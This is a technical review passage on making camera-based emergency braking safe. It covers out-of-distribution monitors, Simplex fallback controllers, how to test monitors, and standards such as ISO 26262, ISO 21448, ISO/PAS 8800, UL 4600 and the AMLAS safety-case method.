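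The true weighting of missed emergencies against false stops is hard to determine. In the Hyundai recall, about one in 94 reports of false braking involved a crash. If every missed emergency ends in a crash of similar severity, a miss is as bad as 94 reported false stops, which favours withholding braking. But if drivers report only one false stop in a hundred, a miss is as bad as 9,400 false stops, which favours braking.

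### A second opinion

Radar can avoid much of this trade-off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a simple radar rule misses 10% of emergencies and brakes falsely in 1% of ordinary encounters, both worse than the camera brake. If the car follows the radar rule only during alarms, misses fall to 1.6% and false braking to 0.03%, both lower than with the camera brake alone.

This works because the camera brake is much less reliable during alarms. With these numbers, it is wrong in 68% of flagged emergencies and 7% of flagged ordinary encounters. A fallback therefore only has to outperform the camera brake during alarms.

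The calculation assumes that the radar's errors are unrelated to the alarms. Heavy rain can impair radars as well as cameras, and radars also produce false detections, for example from steel plates and bridges. Developers should measure the fallback's error rates in the conditions that cause alarms, because its average performance could be misleading.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is an established way to organize such a switch. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that it began as a way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, and calls the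 switching logic the main difficulty.

The usual rule is to switch to the fallback while it can still keep the car safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the module takes over if the next action would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the fallback cannot guarantee safety. For emergency braking, the fallback can be full braking. At 95 km/h on a dry road, the module must take over before the gap shrinks to the 44 m stopping distance plus the distance the car covers while the brakes respond.

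This is in effect a conventional emergency brake that backs up the learned one. It does not prevent false braking, because a car that brakes for no reason never gets too close to anything ahead. It also needs the correct distance to the obstacle. If the module uses the perception network's estimate and that estimate is 11 m too long, about the largest error in the simulated crash, full braking starts 11 m too late and the car hits the obstacle at 48 km/h. An out-of-distribution alarm can help by making the module switch to another distance sensor.

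The fallback's assumptions about the car can also be wrong, for example on a wet road. The verified controller in *SL1-Simplex* (2020) therefore learns an updated model of the vehicle as conditions change.

Full braking is simple enough to analyse in advance, but a fallback that also steers is much harder to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with safety checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. Its case studies involve groups of robots and F-16 aircraft. In a car, these checks would still depend on knowing where the obstacles are.

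*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses that problem by running a geometric lidar algorithm alongside the neural network. The algorithm uses the angles between neighbouring laser points to separate obstacles from the ground. It does not identify the obstacles, because a car has to avoid them whatever they are. The car brakes if the algorithm finds an obstacle that the network has missed and the car could collide with it within the time needed to stop. The system checks for disagreement between the algorithm and the network continuously and does not need an out-of-distribution alarm.

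Because the algorithm is simple, Bansal and colleagues can calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the lidar to detect it at a given distance. They also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, in which 7,565 obstacles posed a risk of collision. It met their detection criteria for 7,402 of these. They examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the labels were too large or that the algorithm had split one obstacle into several, so they counted none as missed. However, their analysis sets no upper bound on how often the lidar reports obstacles that don't exist, and therefore none on false braking.

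### Slowing down early

Bansal and colleagues also derive a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the car's deceleration, L the longest processing delay, and D the distance at which the lidar reliably detects an obstacle, minus a safety margin. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and 70 m to stop, the limit is about 110 km/h at 8 m/s² and 88 km/h at 5 m/s². If fog cuts the 70 m to 35 m, the limit at 5 m/s² falls to about 60 km/h. Below the limit, they guarantee that the car avoids stationary obstacles above a minimum height, as long as the lidar model's assumptions hold.

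Slowing down is also a reasonable response to an alarm when no obstacle is in sight. In the earlier wet motorway example, slowing from 95 to 80 km/h before the obstacle appears gives the car 2.3 seconds to start braking instead of 1.2.

A false alarm does little harm if the car only slows down gently. Slowing from 95 to 80 km/h at 1 m/s² takes about four seconds. If the driver behind needs two seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 2 m during those two seconds, compared with 16 m under hard braking. But slowing down gently does not help if the shift begins just as the obstacle appears.

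### Estimating the risk

The right response also depends on how dangerous the situation is, which an out-of-distribution alarm alone doesn't show. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines such alarms with other information to estimate the current collision rate. It uses a bow-tie diagram, in which threats on the left lead to a central event and then to consequences on the right, unless barriers stop the sequence.

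In their CARLA example, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is the neural network that drives the car. If it fails, the central event occurs, which is that the car approaches an obstacle too fast. The second barrier is a radar-based emergency brake, and the consequence is a collision. For each threat,

collision rate = threat rate × P(network fails) × P(emergency brake fails).

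Both probabilities depend on current conditions. The network's depends on the monitor's output and on whether the cameras are blurred or blocked, and the emergency brake's on rain and radar faults. For example, suppose there are two threats a minute, the network fails in 10% of them and the radar brake in 20%. The rate is 0.04 collisions a minute. If an alarm raises the network's failure probability to 50% and rain raises the brake's to 40%, the rate is 0.4, ten times as high. (These numbers are invented too.)

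Hartsell and colleagues used 300 simulated scenes to estimate how often the network fails to slow down for a vehicle. They compared the predicted collision rates with the outcomes of 608 test runs, which averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. The predictions fitted the outcomes better than a constant rate did, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. The difference of 30.9 is strong evidence that the estimates are informative, but they raised the probability assigned to each run's outcome by only about 5% on average. The method also overestimated the risk when it predicted more than one collision a minute.

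The risk calculation took only 0.3 ms, but the monitors that supply its inputs raised the total time per cycle from 24 to 217 ms, even on a powerful desktop computer. A car at 95 km/h travels almost 6 m in 217 ms.

Hartsell and colleagues use ReSonAte only to estimate the risk and leave controller switching to future work. Two years later, a group that included some of the same researchers worked on switching. Yuhas and Easwaran nevertheless describe ReSonAte itself as a way to select the best controller.

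### Switching back without flickering

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses different methods to decide when to switch to the safety controller and when to switch back. While the learned controller drives, a small network predicts the speed and collision risk of both controllers, and the car switches as soon as the safety controller scores better. Before the car switches back, a planner simulates how the weather, traffic and sensor faults might develop over the next three stretches of road. This takes about 0.9 seconds, which is acceptable because the safety controller is already driving.

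Without precautions, a car can switch rapidly back and forth between modes when a score fluctuates around its threshold. Luo and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the number of previous switches. The penalty applies only to switching back, so it never delays a switch to safety. They also forbid switching back at intersections, in roundabouts and during lane changes.

They tested this on four CARLA tracks, with 30 runs on each. In one set of tests, the centre camera became blocked partway through and stayed blocked.

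| Control method | Unfinished runs out of 120 |
| --- | --- |
| Learned controller alone | 72 |
| Switch to safety, never back | 31 |
| Switch back whenever the next step looks better | 33 |
| Switch back after planning | 6 |

Thirty of the 31 unfinished runs with one-way switching were on a suburban track where the safety controller also failed every time on its own. That controller was CARLA's autopilot, which gets information such as the positions of traffic signs directly from the simulator. It was not a safe fallback on that track even with this advantage, so developers need to test the fallback as thoroughly as the component it replaces.

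A simpler remedy for flickering is to use two thresholds and a waiting time. For example, the car could enter the fallback when the score exceeds 100 and leave it only after the score has stayed below 50 for five seconds. Once an emergency stop has begun, the car should keep braking until it stops or an independent sensor shows that the road is clear, because at 95 km/h it travels 13 m if the brakes are released for half a second.

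*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) avoids sudden changes by mixing the two controllers' commands with weights that vary over time. This could make the return to normal driving smoother, but it is risky in an emergency. If the fallback commands braking at 8 m/s² and the learned controller commands no braking, an equal mix gives 4 m/s², which doubles the stopping distance.

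In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to use the fallback less often. They note that safety filters, which use online optimization to keep commands safe, can cause chattering, or rapid changes in the commands. They use several verified fallback controllers and calculate during operation which states each can recover from, so the learned controller can stay in charge in more situations. The system remained safe when they introduced faults in simulation and on a real path-following robot.

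### Planning for the worst case

A car can also keep the same planner after an alarm and change only what it assumes about other road users. In *Out-of-Distribution Runtime Adaptation with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) tested this on a simulated car approaching a crossing pedestrian.

Ten small neural networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the previous 14. The nonconformity score measures how widely the ten predictions spread in the direction where they disagree most. The calibration set has 100 examples, each from a different recorded pedestrian, and the alarm threshold is the fourth-highest of their scores.

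Normally, the car plans a path around the pedestrian's predicted positions. During an alarm, it instead avoids every position the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 m/s, a fast run. These positions fill a circle with a radius of 4.5 m after one second and 9 m after two. The car checks for an alarm and replans about every 0.2 seconds.

Contreras and colleagues ran 20 simulations based on ten real pedestrian paths. In half of the simulations, the pedestrian turned after 1.3 seconds and ran toward the car, as if staging an accident for insurance money. The car avoided a collision in all 20 simulations and got past the pedestrian in 60% of the normal runs. With predictions alone, it got past in 70% of the normal runs but collided with pedestrians who ran at it. With worst-case planning all the time, it had no collisions but never reached its destination.

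The monitor raised false alarms in 12 of 270 normal checks, or 4.4%, close to the 4% it was designed for. It raised an alarm in 210 of the 230 checks after the pedestrian's behaviour changed, or 91.3%. The 20 misses were the first two checks after the change in each of the ten runs. This delayed detection by roughly half a second, in which the gap between the car and the pedestrian could shrink by about 7 m.

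The monitor raises a false alarm at 4.4% of checks, or about once every five seconds. That would be intolerable if each one caused hard braking, but here the car only gives the pedestrian more room for a moment. In one run, it switched to worst-case planning by mistake and then recovered. A milder response therefore allows a more sensitive monitor. However, the experiment assumes that the car knows the pedestrian's exact position, so the method would not help if the perception network missed the pedestrian.

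### With and without a driver

Handing over to the driver only works if there is enough time. Even if the alarm comes the moment the obstacle appears and the driver reacts within two seconds, the driver would be in time in only two of the six situations in the earlier table of time limits: the dry motorway, with 0.1 seconds to spare, and the pedestrian on a dry road at 50 km/h, with nothing to spare. With half a second of detection delay, the driver would be too late in both. A driver who has stopped watching the road may need much longer. A car at 95 km/h would travel 264 m during a ten-second reaction time.

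A warning is more useful for lasting problems, such as steady rain or a camera that has shifted out of place. The driver can then slow down and pay more attention before an emergency. The car should still brake for obstacles that the radar confirms, because a driver who has just received a warning may not be ready to take over.

In a driver-assistance system, the presence of a driver is another reason not to brake on an alarm. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and false braking as barely controllable. Their rating for missed pedestrians is probably too optimistic, since emergency braking is meant for drivers who have not reacted. But if drivers prevented half of the crashes after a miss, each miss would count half as much, and the limits in the invented example would double to about 840 and 5,000 false stops per miss.

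A driverless car has no driver to brake when the emergency braking system switches itself off, so withholding braking is much harder to justify unless another sensor shows that the road is clear. But a driverless car also controls its own speed and route, so it can slow down at the first sign of trouble, while a basic emergency brake in a human-driven car normally leaves speed to the driver until a collision is imminent.

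A driverless car also has to get to a safe place, because stopping in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how to combine a fallback controller that guarantees both safety and reaching a goal with one that guarantees only safety, but can do so under different conditions. For example, the first could steer the car to the hard shoulder, and the second could take over and brake if another vehicle blocked the way.

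## Testing the monitor

Developers can make a weak monitor look good by choosing the shifts or the alarm threshold after seeing its scores. To avoid this, they should first write down which shifts they will test, how strong each will be and what counts as a pass. Then they divide the data, tune the monitor and run the test once. If they change the monitor afterwards, they need new test runs.

### Preparing the data

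The data should be split into four groups, for training, calibration, tuning and testing, with all images from one drive in the same group. Yuhas and Easwaran instead took the training and validation images for their object detector from the same 20 simulated clips. Each clip has 500 images, at 30 a second, of which they used 300 for training and 100 for validation. They don't say how they chose them, but if they chose at random, about 84% of the validation images come directly before or after a training image. A good validation score would then partly reflect memorization of the clips. The monitor's training and calibration images also came from those 20 clips.

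The test group should include gradual, sudden and combined shifts, some of them of kinds that the developers did not use for tuning. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested gradual and combined shifts. They modified Udacity's driving simulator so that rain, snow, fog or darkness builds up and fades over 60 seconds. In some runs, darkness coincides with one of the other three. Each run therefore covers many strengths of a shift, but nothing changes suddenly. A monitor for emergency braking also needs tests with sudden shifts, such as low sun at the end of a tunnel or a splash of mud on the lens.

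Testing combinations of shifts matters because one shift can hide another. Fog may lower an autoencoder's anomaly score while rain raises it, so a monitor that detects heavy rain alone could miss the same rain in fog.

### Running the brake

The brake has to run in closed loop, so that its commands move the simulated car and change the next image. In their reinforcement learning benchmark, Mittag and colleagues edit recorded runs to imitate faulty readings, but they rerun the simulation for faulty actions or altered physics, because these change which states the controller reaches. Testers of a brake have to rerun the simulation even for faulty images. If they only add rain to a recording of a successful stop, the car still stops, whatever distance the perception network now estimates.

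In their rain experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos ran the simulation live but stopped each run at the first alarm. They therefore measured how often the monitor detected the rain, but not how many collisions it could have prevented. To measure prevented collisions, a tester can run each scenario three times with the same starting speed and weather: once with the learned brake alone, once with the monitor and fallback added, and once with the fallback alone.

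Suppose the car crashes in 40 of 100 simulated scenarios with the learned brake alone and in 10 with the monitor added. The monitor may have prevented 30 crashes, or prevented 35 and caused 5 new ones, and the tester should report which. If the car crashes in only 8 with the fallback alone, it would be safer without the learned brake in these scenarios. The simulation also needs another car following the test car, since false braking rarely causes a collision on an empty road.

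### What to report

The main results of a monitor test are the number of false alarms per hour of normal driving, the share of harmful shifts it misses, the detection delay (including the slowest cases), and the number of collisions avoided and caused.

Many papers report only the AUC, the chance that a random out-of-distribution (shifted) image scores higher than a random normal one. This can favour the wrong monitor. Suppose monitor A scores half of all shifted images above every normal image, but scores the other half no differently from normal ones. Its AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Monitor B scores every shifted image above 90% of normal images but below the remaining 10%, so its AUC is 0.90. B has the higher AUC, but only A is usable for braking. A can catch half of the shifted images with no false alarms, whereas B can't catch any without also flagging 10% of normal images, which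 is 7,200 an hour at 20 images a second.

Stocco and Calzana tested two versions of the SelfOracle monitor, which had similar AUCs of 0.924 and 0.915. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of normal driving, the first caught 77% of upcoming failures and the second only 10%. The second raised no false alarms in normal driving, so its threshold was probably far too high.

The better version of the monitor flagged 4.6% of stretches of normal driving, each about three seconds long, or roughly 55 an hour. (The paper's introduction gives 1%, which doesn't match its results table.) In changed conditions that did not lead to a failure, it flagged 11.9% of stretches, or about 140 an hour. Only 28% of its alarms in changed conditions came before a failure. With a stricter threshold, false alarms in normal driving fell to about two an hour, but the monitor caught only 56% of failures.

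AUC also doesn't measure when the alarm comes. A monitor can even get a higher AUC because its scores rise toward the end of every approach, normal or not, unless the test compares scores at similar distances from the obstacle.

### Where does out-of-distribution begin?

A tester who counts correct and false alarms has to decide where normal conditions end. Cai and Koutsoukos put the boundary at rain level 20, the edge of the training range. The choice matters a lot when the rain increases gradually. If the rain rises by 0.3 levels per image, an alarm 18 images after level 20 comes at level 25.4. The table shows how the same alarm would count with other boundaries.

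| Boundary | How the alarm counts |
| --- | --- |
| Level 10 | Correct, 51 images late |
| Level 20 | Correct, 18 images late |
| Level 25 | Correct, about 1 image late |
| Level 30 | False alarm, 15 images early |

A developer could thus cut the reported delay from 2.6 seconds to almost zero without changing the monitor. The average delay of zero that Yang and colleagues reported has this problem.

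Yuhas and Easwaran set the boundary at 10% rain, where their object detector began to perform worse. This boundary is closer to what matters for safety, but it is specific to that detector. (They drew the rain onto finished images, so their percentages aren't comparable with CARLA's levels.) They retrained the detector with many image sizes to find the best design but kept the boundary at 10%, though each version may start to fail at a different rain level. Their training images also had no more than 10% rain, so the experiment can't show whether the monitor responds to unfamiliar rain or to rain that causes errors.

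Both boundaries leave out the failures on familiar inputs that Hodge and colleagues describe. It is better to record the strength of the shift and the error in the distance estimate for every run, then plot the alarm rate and the error against the rain level. Readers can then set the boundary that their own car needs.

### Does an alarm mean danger?

Inputs can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. In the experiment with misleading lines painted on the road, Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69, so the alarms did not help predict which runs would end in a crash.

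Cai and Koutsoukos report no test runs on the same corner without the lines, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. It could be high, because the monitor was trained and calibrated on only 633 images, about a minute of driving at 10 images a second, in two kinds of weather. Cai and Koutsoukos also leave open whether a monitor could predict from the images alone which runs will end in a crash.

Lin and colleagues argue for monitoring safety directly, and they support this with a simulation of a cart balancing a pole. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, then measured how unusual the motion became and whether the pole stayed up. The small neural network controlling the cart kept the pole up under many of the new settings, even though the motion was very unlike the training data. It performed well with different masses and worse with stronger gravity.

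### Predicting failures

SelfOracle was an early attempt to predict failures. Its score is an ordinary reconstruction error, but its test is different because an alarm counts as correct only if the car later crashes or leaves the road. Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving and set the threshold in its upper tail. In their example, normal errors average 0.038, and a 1% false-alarm rate gives a threshold of about 0.065. The monitor compares the average of the last few errors with this threshold, so one odd image does not trigger an alarm.

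The researchers tested the monitor on three networks that steer a car around three tracks at up to 30 mph. An alarm counted only if it came at least 50 images, or more than four seconds, before the failure. Surprisingly, requiring even earlier alarms barely worsened the results. The researchers suggest that this is partly because conditions change gradually throughout each run. The monitor may therefore have recognized bad weather, in which failures are common, rather than the approach of any particular failure.

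*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with ensembles. An ensemble is a group of similar networks, and its score is how much their steering commands disagree. The comparison used 265 failures from the Udacity simulator, some in bad weather and others in sunshine because the driving network itself was faulty. The table gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and then recall (the share of failures caught), averaged over alarms one, two and three seconds before a failure.

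| Cause of the failures | SelfOracle | 10 networks | 50 networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme weather and darkness | 72%, 95% | 42%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Milder weather | 44%, 84% | 96%, 92% | 91%, 90% |
| Faulty driving network | 65%, 57% | 100%, 95% | 98%, 93% |

The failures in the last row are the most important because they happened in normal weather, where a monitor of unfamiliar inputs has little to detect. SelfOracle missed 43% of these failures, while the ensemble of ten missed 5%. The ensemble was also faster, taking under 5 ms per image on a desktop processor, compared with 12.8 ms for SelfOracle.

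Grewal and colleagues tuned on the test set, since they report each method at the confidence level that scored best on these same failures. They set the thresholds for each row from only one normal drive. They rank the methods by a score that weights recall three times as heavily as precision, which suits a warning light better than hard braking. The ensembles apparently consisted of healthy networks that scored recorded images from the faulty network's drives, so they can't have measured the faulty network's own uncertainty. The ensembles may have reacted to the car drifting out of its lane, and a failure to brake for a stopped car might give them no such visible clue.

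Newer monitors learn from recorded failures. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) train a small model to predict failures from a driving network's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the road. The model reached an AUC of 0.833 for failures within the next two seconds, compared with 0.715 for a check on whether successive outputs are consistent. The model adds only 2.67% to the running time.

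A monitor may not need access to the network's internals. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained one monitor on the internals of a driving network called VAD and another on only the car's state, the driving command and the planned path. The second was better at predicting when the planned path would be badly wrong, with an AUC of 0.924 against 0.868. For a network that maps road lanes, a monitor that used only the outputs also had the higher AUC, 0.825 against 0.780. Tests of a complex monitor for a brake should therefore include a simple monitor that uses only the distance estimate, the speed and the brake command.

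The most direct way to catch missed braking is to predict when the object detector has overlooked a person. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to do this. The monitor compares the detector with a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data, to find cases in which the detector's internal features look normal but its result is unreliable. This could help with small or unusual pedestrians, whom an image score easily misses. But such a monitor needs many labelled examples of overlooked people, and it may not recognize a kind of miss that the examples don't include.

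### Predicting the collision

Lin and colleagues propose a safety monitor that predicts the car's path instead of assessing its inputs. A network uses the last five time steps to predict the next five. The monitor then calculates the safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the required distance. If the car must stay 0.3 m from a wall and its predicted path comes within 0.5 m, the margin is 0.2 m.

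The prediction may be wrong, so the monitor subtracts an allowance C based on recent prediction errors and raises an alarm if the result is negative. Adaptive conformal prediction keeps adjusting this allowance. The target is for the allowance to be too small in a share δ of steps, here 10%. At each step t, the monitor uses an adjusted share δₜ to pick C from the past errors, and then updates it:

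δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the allowance was too small and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.005. Each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the allowance larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The method also saves badly predicted stretches of driving and trains additional prediction networks on them.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor in simulation, on a model car in a corridor and on a race car among other vehicles. The table shows results for two kinds of shift, each at its most severe.

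| Method | Five lidar rays missing: recall, precision | Five other cars instead of one: recall, precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction without an allowance | 0.48, 1.00 | 0.82, 0.71 |
| With the adaptive allowance | 0.56, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.54 |
| With additional training as well | 0.94, 0.76 | 0.98, 0.59 |

The full method raised its alarms almost five steps ahead, the maximum. However, most of the improvement with missing lidar rays came from training on earlier runs with the same fault. When the fault was new, the monitor missed 44% of collisions, which is a serious limitation because emergency braking has to work before there are crashes to train on. With five other cars, about two in five alarms were false.

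The method's guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, but it applies only to a long-run average. Over T steps, the allowance can be too small up to δT + (δ + γ)/γ times. For a seven-second braking approach at 20 steps a second, that is 14 + 21 = 35 steps, or 1.75 seconds, and these could all come immediately before the crash.

Lin and colleagues assume the monitor knows the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, which is a more basic problem for a camera-based brake. In the simulated rain crash, the distance estimate was up to 11 m off. If the estimate is 11 m too long, a predicted margin of 2 m means a collision. An input monitor can flag the rainy image even though the predicted path looks safe.

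That is the best reason to keep input monitors, along with their needing no examples of failures. The advantage of failure predictors is that they can ignore harmless novelty, which causes many of the input monitor's alarms. A car could use both, relying on the predicted margin while the input monitor reports normal images and recalculating the margin with the radar's distance during an alarm. None of these experiments tested this combination on an emergency brake.

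### Errors that persist

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier benchmarks for reinforcement-learning controllers mostly added noise that was independent at every step, or made a fixed change such as stronger gravity. These benchmarks mostly left out noise that carries over from one step to the next, although real faults often persist. A smudge on a lens, for example, distorts every image in a similar way.

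Whether distance errors are independent from one image to the next matters for braking. Averaging over 20 images reduces independent errors of 5 m to about 1 m, but it doesn't help if the estimate is 5 m too long in every image.

To test for this, Nasvytis and colleagues trained controllers with independent noise and then changed the noise partway through each run, so that each value depended on the previous one:

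Yₜ = 0.95 Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where ε is fresh random noise. In other runs, each value depended on the one two steps earlier. The overall strength of the noise stayed the same. PEDM, the transition detector that did well in the comparisons described earlier, had an average AUC of only 0.59 when the noise affected the controller's readings and 0.57 when it affected the simulated physics. On a plain series of noise values, it scored 0.51, no better than guessing.

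Their own detector, DEXTER, calculates many statistics over the last ten readings, such as the number of peaks and how strongly each value resembles earlier ones. It then scores them with isolation forests. DEXTER had the best AUC in 30 of the 32 new tests. On the plain noise series, it raised an alarm after 20 to 28 steps on average, while PEDM never did within the 200-step limit.

The older tests gave a different ranking. When a severe change shifted every action of a pole-balancing controller, PEDM took about one step to raise an alarm and DEXTER took 53. DEXTER was generally better at detecting minor changes, and Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two. Testing only one kind of change would have favored the detector that is worse at the other, so a brake's tests should include both sudden jumps in the distance estimate and small errors that last for several seconds.

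Mittag and colleagues found that delayed readings are another difficult case. Each reading is normal but arrives late, as can happen on an overloaded computer. At 95 km/h, a distance reading that is 0.2 seconds old is 5 m too long.

### From simulator to road

All the braking tests described here ran in simulators, which leave out some of the dangers of rain. CARLA's rain, for example, does not make the road slippery. In the crash run, the car would have had 34 m left one second after the rain passed level 20. At a wet-road deceleration of 5 m/s², it would need about 25 m to stop. Another 0.4 seconds for processing and brake pressure would use 6 m more, leaving only 3 m. Testers should lower the simulated friction whenever they add rain, or the monitor will seem to have more time than it does.

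Real cameras also get dirty and wet. Mud stays in one place while the scene moves behind it, drops on the windscreen blur parts of the image, wipers sweep across the view, and the car ahead throws up spray. Neither Cai and Koutsoukos nor Yuhas and Easwaran tested these effects. A monitor trained on clean simulated images might raise an alarm at every stroke of the wipers or fail to detect a film of dirt that blurs a pedestrian into the background.

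There is little direct evidence on how monitors transfer from simulated to real images. In the closest comparison, by Feng and colleagues, optical flow was far better than the autoencoder on simulated rainy images but had a slightly lower AUC on real ones. The datasets also differed in size and scenery, so simulation may not be the only reason. Still, a developer who relied only on the simulated results could have chosen the wrong monitor. Even the real images had artificial rain, so the comparison provides little evidence about water on a lens. Yuhas and Easwaran warn that results from simulated rare events may not hold for a physical car, and that collecting data on such events on the road could be dangerous.

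False alarms are much easier to measure on the road than missed shifts. While a person drives, the car can run the monitor and record its alarms without acting on them. A hundred cars driving two hours a day would collect the 10,000 hours needed to check the tolerable false-alarm rate in 50 days. To measure missed shifts, developers can use a test track with sprinklers, dirty lenses and soft targets, and repeat the scenarios in the simulator. If the monitor's scores or delays differ between the track and the simulator, its simulated results for shifts too dangerous to stage need a correspondingly larger safety margin.

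## Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues describe it as the most widely used way to show that a safety-critical system is safe enough. Test results are part of the evidence, but the developer must also argue that the pass marks were strict enough and that the results will hold on the road.

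### What the standards ask

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor, a memory error or a software bug. In the simulated rain crash, the camera, computer and software all worked as designed, so a developer could follow ISO 26262 carefully and still build a brake that fails this way. The standard also covers some monitor failures, such as a bug that makes the monitor miss its deadline. The current edition dates from 2018. A draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* reached the ballot stage in October 2026, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gives 2027 as the earliest date for a third edition.

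ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. The rain crash is a typical case. Developers look for conditions that could trigger such a hazard, test known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and change the function if the remaining risk is too high. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so the tampered camera images described earlier would need a separate argument. The current edition dates from 2022, and ISO has registered a project to replace it, according to the project's web page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*.

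ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. According to its introduction, it applies to AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. A neural network that monitors a brake therefore needs its own safety requirements, data and tests. The chapter on operation covers technical safety measures, data from the field, retraining and regular re-evaluation of the safety argument. The specification sets no detailed product requirements because AI has too many uses in cars and changes too quickly.

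ISO already lists this first edition for revision and will replace it with a series of full international standards. On October 7, 2026, ISO registered the project for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will contain the general requirements. DIN has been working since June 2026 on a technical report that could help with monitors, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

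UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would apply to a robotaxi's emergency brake but not to one that assists a driver. It requires a safety case that addresses what the vehicle does when it leaves its operational design domain. Developers must also define measurements that show, after release, whether the safety case's claims still hold.

Neither the published scope of ISO 21448 nor the table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 mentions out-of-distribution detection. A monitor fits into ISO 21448 as a measure against known weaknesses and into ISO/PAS 8800 as a technical safety measure during operation. But the developer has to decide what it should detect, how quickly, and how often it may be wrong.

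### AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, turns such general requirements into a procedure. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Translate these into measurable requirements for the component.
3. Specify, collect and check the data, with separate sets for development, internal tests and verification.
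4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify the model on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install the model in the system and test the two together.

Together, the stages involve 34 artefacts, labelled A to HH, including requirements, data sets, test results and the model itself. Each stage ends with an argument, drawn as a diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For example, the claim that a model meets its requirements rests partly on the claim that the verification data are adequate, which is supported by a log of how the testers chose the data.

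AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct when the first stage begins. If they are wrong, for example because nobody thought of people lying in the road, a developer can complete all 34 artefacts without finding the mistake.

### A safety case for a simulated brake

SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, is the best public example of AMLAS in use. Borg and colleagues published its code, its 185 GB of images and the full safety argument. They believe this is the first complete and open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. They stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real car.

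The safety case covers an operational design domain kept as simple as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, on a clear day with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The pedestrian must be upright, so people sitting or lying in the road are excluded.

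A radar tracks objects ahead. If the time to collision falls below four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, an object detector trained to find pedestrians. If YOLOv5s finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the detection resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

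Braking four seconds before impact is early. At 70 km/h, the car is still 78 m away and needs only 24 m to stop at 8 m/s², so it could wait another 2.8 seconds. When it brakes, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s is still 6 m from the point of impact, and on a real road would often stop at the kerb. Braking hard for everyone who walks toward the road would be a form of false braking, but SMIRK's tests can't detect it because the pedestrians in them never stop or turn.

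Borg and colleagues rate the severity of missed braking as very high and that of false braking as high, since both can kill. They then set these requirements for the pedestrian detector:

- It detects at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m.
- It misses at most 7% within 50 m.
- It makes at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 m in no more than one image.
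- It places pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position.
- It processes at least 10 images a second.

The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could reach it. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions, which is a common weakness in safety arguments for learned components. Hodge and colleagues warn that even a system that is right 99% of the time can be seriously hazardous.

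### The autoencoder

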